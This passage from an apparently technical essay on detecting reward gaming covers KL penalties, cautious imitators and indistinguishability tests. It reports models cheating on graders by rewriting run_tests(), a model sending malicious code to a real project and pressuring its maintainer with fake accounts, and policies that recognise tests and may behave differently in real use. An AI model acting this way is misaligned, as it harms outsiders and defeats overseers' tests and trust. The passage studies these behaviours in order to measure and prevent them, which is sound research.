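| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat policies | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
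| Mixtral against the 20-nat policies | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat policies | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

With a KL divergence of 10 nats from the imitator, a policy can always do something that the imitator does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept saying nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the policy is probably further from the people who wrote the data than from Mixtral.

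The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that reward training can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow, and that the policy can then continue the pattern with little penalty. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that reward-maximising policies are simple in general. It also didn't involve an unprecedented event, because the policies trained in the same kind of conversation that the researchers then examined.

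When the researchers allowed longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the KL per token fell, which might suggest behavior closer to Mixtral's. A tester should therefore let conversations run as long as users' conversations do and add up KL over the whole conversation. Counting empty replies would then reveal this fault. A pattern is harder to detect when it starts only after something that no test conversation contains.

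### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose the cautious imitator described earlier, which asks a person for help where plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) had set out the theory of such an imitator for settings where mistakes are permanent.

Suppose two models of the demonstrator remain after an unprecedented event. One, with weight 0.9, predicts that people will carry on working. The other, with weight 0.1, predicts that they will tamper with their own reward. An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives tampering a 10% chance, which reward training could then increase. The cautious imitator gives each action the lower of the two models' probabilities. This is zero for both working and tampering, so it does nothing itself and asks for help. The person carries on working, which eliminates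 the second model, so the imitator can act alone next time.

To decide which models are plausible, the imitator ranks them by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models, which makes the imitator safer but makes it ask more often. If α is below δ times the true model's starting weight, the imitator keeps the true model throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. If the true model's starting weight is one in a million and the accepted chance of failure is 1%, this guarantee requires an α below 10⁻⁸. Designers can only estimate the starting weight, because they don't know which model is the true one.

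Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the chance of the imitator asking the demonstrator for help falls towards zero over time. They also prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability with the imitator acting instead is bounded. In their example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three demanding clients, each of whom leaves if they conclude that the choices don't follow their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, in which clients should make about 12,300 requests, it asked for help 487 times on average, or on about 4% of requests. No client left in any of 20 runs. The example illustrates how the imitator comes to ask for help less often, but with only three clients whose tastes never changed, it doesn't show how the imitator would act in an unprecedented situation.

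A person has to be available whenever the imitator sends a query, and has to know what to do in the new situation. For language models, the researchers suggest that several separately trained imitators might stand in for the set of plausible models. They hesitate to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the imitators cover every relevant possibility.

A tester could choose test situations by looking for those where imitators trained on the same demonstrations disagree. In those situations the demonstrations don't settle what people would do, so it is most worth paying people for new answers there. But the imitators may all agree on the same wrong answer, and this method would miss those situations.

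### Good behaviour in chats and bad behaviour in tasks

Current systems already behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of this, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the rewards had not encouraged, including attempts at sabotage.

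The researchers then applied ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterwards the model looked aligned in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps. If 30% of such a model's use were agentic, q would be 0.3, and the bound would still be 0.3 even if the model's chat outputs matched people's perfectly.

The chat-style tests were misleading because they sampled the same kind of situation in which safety training had corrected the model's behaviour. A tester should find out which prompts the developers used for safety training and draw much of the test from elsewhere.

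### Replaying an attack on a real project

In a more recent example, from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

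The model had described the maintainer in its reasoning as a simulated character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the model. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program made up responses from the websites the model tried to use. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

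After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three of the seven models.

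Answering questions about a situation thus differs from working in it. A tester could have found that the models' answers closely matched people's and still learned little about what the models would do.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated exercises to see how common such attacks are. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

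| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The researchers did not compare the models with people. But if security professionals doing the same exercises would almost never attack a stranger's project, each rate in the second column is roughly the advantage of a test that distinguishes the model from people by checking for such attacks.

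Models can have low attack rates for different reasons. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 did not attack, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. GPT-5.5's rate of zero might therefore rise in an exercise where attacking is easier. To find out whether a policy would do something, testers should include situations where doing it is easy.

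### Policies that recognise a test

The newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also stated much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the purpose of the exercise 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

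A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack because it expects no harm, and so look worse in tests than it is in real use, while a model that believes its alignment is being tested may hold back and look better. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has stated that the environment is simulated. Mythos 5 often claimed that real people were simulated and gave reasons that didn't support the claim.

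The guessing game from the first section gives a way to limit the second bias, with situations in place of answers and the policy as the tester. Let g be the probability that the policy games its reward in a given situation. Since g is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on the situation, it is itself a test. If no test can tell the test situations from those in real use with an advantage above δ, then

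rate of gaming in use ≤ rate of gaming under test + δ

Suppose a policy classifies 90% of test situations and 5% of real ones as tests, and games its reward whenever it classifies a situation as real. It then games in 10% of test situations and 95% of real ones. The difference, 0.85, equals its advantage at telling the two apart. If it could guess correctly at most 52% of the time when tests and real situations were equally likely, δ would be 0.04, and gaming could be at most four percentage points more common in use than under test.

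Evaluators can try to make δ small. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a test environment whose transcripts four models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment transcripts. This is encouraging but not enough for the inequality, which covers everything the policy can compute, because a policy may respond to cues that it doesn't mention when asked to guess. Newer models may also notice differences that these four missed, so evaluators have to repeat the check for each model.

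## When the policy is meant to outperform people

Developers usually train a policy on a reward model because they want better work than the examples people have written. Such a policy's outputs have to differ from people's, and the policy can fail any check that includes the true reward R, or a good approximation of it, by doing better than people. Failing an indistinguishability check therefore doesn't prove that a policy is gaming its reward model.

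### The robot that stacks blocks slowly

A policy may also differ from people because it can't work the way they do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can fail almost exactly as the person does.

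The person fails 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails has a KL divergence from the person of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, and a total variation distance of 0.95. The person never stacks the blocks slowly, so a robot that always does has an infinite KL divergence and a total variation distance of 1. By both measures, the robot that always fails is the closer imitation. The table also includes a robot that stacks slowly but has the person's success rate.

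| Robot | Trials in which it stacks the blocks | KL from the person | Total variation | Chance that it and the person do the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 3.0 nats | 0.95 | 5% |
| Stacks slowly, sometimes fails | 95% | infinite | 0.95 | 0.25% |
| Always stacks slowly | 100% | infinite | 1 | 0% |

Total variation is the same for the first two robots, and KL divergence is lower for the one that always fails. Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence makes it infinite for all three robots, because the person usually stacks quickly and none of the robots ever does. Quantilizers and chi-squared limits allow larger differences from people, but they still rule out anything people never do, including stacking slowly.

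Christiano concludes that developers don't get a guarantee that a machine will never do anything its user wouldn't do, and that they shouldn't want one. The obvious alternative, maximising a score such as a rater's judgement of how well the machine reproduces the intended behaviour, brings back a reward model with errors to exploit.

Later theory treats this as a common problem in robotics. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, describe a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't get to the halfway point. They recommend aiming for the best policy the robot can carry out, and practising from situations that policy would visit as well as those the expert visited. One of their methods guarantees that the loss in reward is at most three times the distance between the expert and the closest available policy,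 plus sampling error. For a one-step task, they measure this distance as twice the total variation. In the block-stacking example the distance is 1.9, so the bound on the loss is 5.7, which is uninformative because reward runs from 0 to 1 and the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

### Demonstrations that the machine can match

Christiano's proposed repair, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the person to adapt to the machine. He describes a game with three players:

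- Hugh, a person, always completes the task. Within that limit, he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
- Arthur, an AI system, tries to make his work look like Hugh's.
- Eva, another AI system, guesses which of them produced each piece of work.

In the block-stacking task, Eva soon learns that anyone who finishes in three seconds is Hugh, so Hugh slows down to ten. Because Hugh no longer fails, Arthur can't pass as Hugh by failing. Arthur's best imitation is now to stack the blocks slowly, which is what the developers wanted. This works only if Eva can tell success from failure; otherwise, Arthur may pass with work that only looks successful.

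Arthur can learn from the game only tasks that he and Hugh can both do in ways Eva can't tell apart, which Christiano calls the intersection of their abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, a policy limited to this intersection can't move at all. The repair alone may therefore produce a policy that is weaker than either player.

To go further, Christiano suggests that people demonstrate with AI help. One system might perform basic movements under a person's direction while a second system learns to imitate the pair. Developers could then repeat the process with the improved system as the helper, though he is unsure how often this would work. If people average 0.60 on R without help and 0.75 with it, a policy that averages 0.75 can match the assisted demonstrations. But those demonstrations will also contain any of the helper's faults that the person misses,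 so the policy can copy them and still match.

### What a penalty for differing costs

Developers more often keep a policy close to its initial version with a KL penalty. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) measured the downside of this penalty on programming problems with a grader that a model could cheat. Each problem said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but the model could write that function itself. If its version ran without an error, the model got the same reward as for a correct solution.

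The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) that described it as an expert Python programmer. They then tested it on 150 other problems under four conditions: the same system prompt, no system prompt, a generic "helpful assistant" prompt, and a prompt that forbade reward hacking. They counted a response as reward hacking if it contained a wrong solution and a run_tests() function that let that solution pass.

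The experiment compared ordinary reward training with three alternatives. The first added the usual KL penalty under the training prompt. The second, persona-preserving regularization, applied the penalty only to responses without a system prompt. The third, inoculation prompting, used a training prompt that explained the loophole and permitted its use, in the hope that the model would cheat less without that prompt.

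| Method | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Average accuracy, four prompts | Reward hacking, programmer prompt | Highest reward hacking rate, any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 39.5% | 0% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 44.0% | 49.8% | 54.7% |
| KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.7% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| KL penalty with no system prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
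| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 39.1% | 42.7% | 45.1% |

Without a penalty, the model cheated on about half the problems, even under the prompt that forbade it (53.6%). The usual KL penalty stopped the cheating but kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt. Applying the penalty only when there was no system prompt removed nearly all the cheating and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

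The evidence on cheating is much stronger than the evidence on accuracy. Under the programmer prompt, accuracy differs between the two penalties by 3.5 points, or about five problems, and it often varied by several points between training runs. Still, the second penalty gave higher accuracy under all four prompts. When Zhao and colleagues varied its weight from 0.01 to 1, reward hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under these prompts, and heavier weights mainly reduced accuracy.

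They attribute this to a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. They think holding that persona in place makes cheating rarer everywhere, so it comes up less often in training and is reinforced less. The result was different when they taught the same model to cheat from examples. With a similar penalty, it cheated 74.2% of the time under its training prompt and 10.7% on average under others. A tester who never used the training prompt would have missed most of the cheating.

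Other experiments have found that a KL penalty can limit learning. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, with another language model as the judge. Accuracy started at 37.5%. Without a penalty it fell to 1.9% as the model learned to fool the judge, and with a KL penalty it rose to 55.5%. It rose further, to 67.8%, when they replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward.

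The KL penalty can also preserve errors that the initial model already makes. The ideal policy for this penalty keeps the odds between any two equally rewarded answers the same as in the initial model. If a grader accepts both a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one therefore keeps its share of the accepted answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) demonstrated this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny model, 64 multiplication problems and a grader that accepted one wrong answer to each. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training without a penalty cut the wrong answers' share of accepted answers from about 13% to 2.5%. A strong KL penalty kept the share at its original level, and accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 97.8% without the penalty.

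Accepting this tradeoff does not always prevent reward hacking, either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against a language-model judge showed similar reward hacking at every penalty weight tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

### Matching only on suspected errors

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a tester could separate cheating from improvement by running one test for wrong solutions that pass by rewriting run_tests() and another for correct solutions. Under the programmer prompt, the first test distinguished the ordinarily trained model from the untrained model with an advantage of 0.498, and the second did so with an advantage of 0.074. When the penalty was applied only without a system prompt, the advantages were 0.002 and 0.062. Requiring a full match with the untrained model would rule out both differences, although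 only the first is a sign of gaming.

Testers can apply the same idea more widely, because what matters is whether the policy exploits the reward model's errors, not how closely it resembles people overall. They can require the policy to match people on tests for suspected errors. On tests of quality, they can require only that it do no worse than people, or set no requirement. Suppose a camera judges whether the robot has stacked its blocks, and the robot's arm can fool the camera by hiding the pile. The tester can require the robot's arm to hide the pile no more often than a person's arm does, require at least the person's success rate, and ignore speed. The robot that works slowly but succeeds 95% of the time would then pass, and the one that always fails would not.

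In an earlier example, a reward model overrated invented references by 0.3 and opening praise by 0.1, and these two habits accounted for its error to within 0.02 on any answer. If a policy matches people on both habits to within 0.01, the habits can add at most 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.004 to its lead over people on the reward model, and the remaining error can add at most 0.04. If the policy outscores people by 0.20 on the reward model, it therefore outscores them by at least 0.156 on R.

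Testers first need a list of suspected errors, which software can help them compile. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that generates possible explanations for a reward model's preferences and filters them using altered answers. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one open reward model, the method identified six potential weaknesses, including a preference for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

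The result depends on what each test counts. If a better policy finds real sources for 40% of its answers and people do so for 20%, a test that counts citations has an advantage of 0.20, and the policy fails for doing better work. A test that counts only invented sources has an advantage of zero, but it takes more effort to run because someone has to look up the sources.

Partial matching does not protect against errors that are not on the list, and training can push the policy towards those errors. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty on long answers. As they strengthened the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, which a tester whose list contained only length would have counted as a success. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions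 fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at their initial levels.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The difference appears in what the policy writes after training, so they recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy on the trained policy's own answers. Even then, the result covers only the features the tester measured.

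### Expert checks on the answers that differ most

Experts can look for unlisted errors by reading the policy's answers, and they can provide information that the reward model can't. Suppose a grader accepts two kinds of answer, and the developers don't know which kind is right. The grader's verdicts would be the same whichever it was, so a change that makes one kind rarer could remove either errors or correct answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use this argument to prove that no method relying only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. KL penalties have the same limit. Expert labels can show which kind is right. In small experiments, including one with a language model, a correction based on labels for some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

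Experts can't read everything, so testers might send them the answers that differ most from the reference. If the reference is a base policy, testers can rank answers by density ratio. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how far each answer lies from a fine-tuned model's usual answers, using the internal representation of a reward model designed by the researchers. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers. The method flags an answer if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would lie that far out. If its statistical assumptions hold, it therefore also flags about 100 of every 10,000 ordinary answers. An unusually good answer may be an outlier too, so an expert should read flagged answers before anyone treats them as gaming.

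Suppose a policy games its reward model in 300 of 10,000 answers, and 240 of those are among the 500 that differ most from the reference. Experts who read those 500 see 240 cases, whereas a random 500 would contain about 15. But if they read only those 500, they learn nothing about the other 9,500, which contain the remaining 60 cases. If they also read 100 of the 9,500 at random and find no gaming, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate among the 9,500 is below about 3%, or about 280 answers. Christiano likewise proposes calling in a person both at random and when another system flags a possible error.

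This method is weakest against gaming that resembles ordinary human work, such as opening with praise because reviewers like it. It also depends on the experts recognising a bad answer. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues often didn't, and judging becomes harder when the policy is better at the task than its judges. Experts therefore need more time than those evaluators had, and ways to check the result directly, such as running a program on new inputs or looking up the sources an answer cites.
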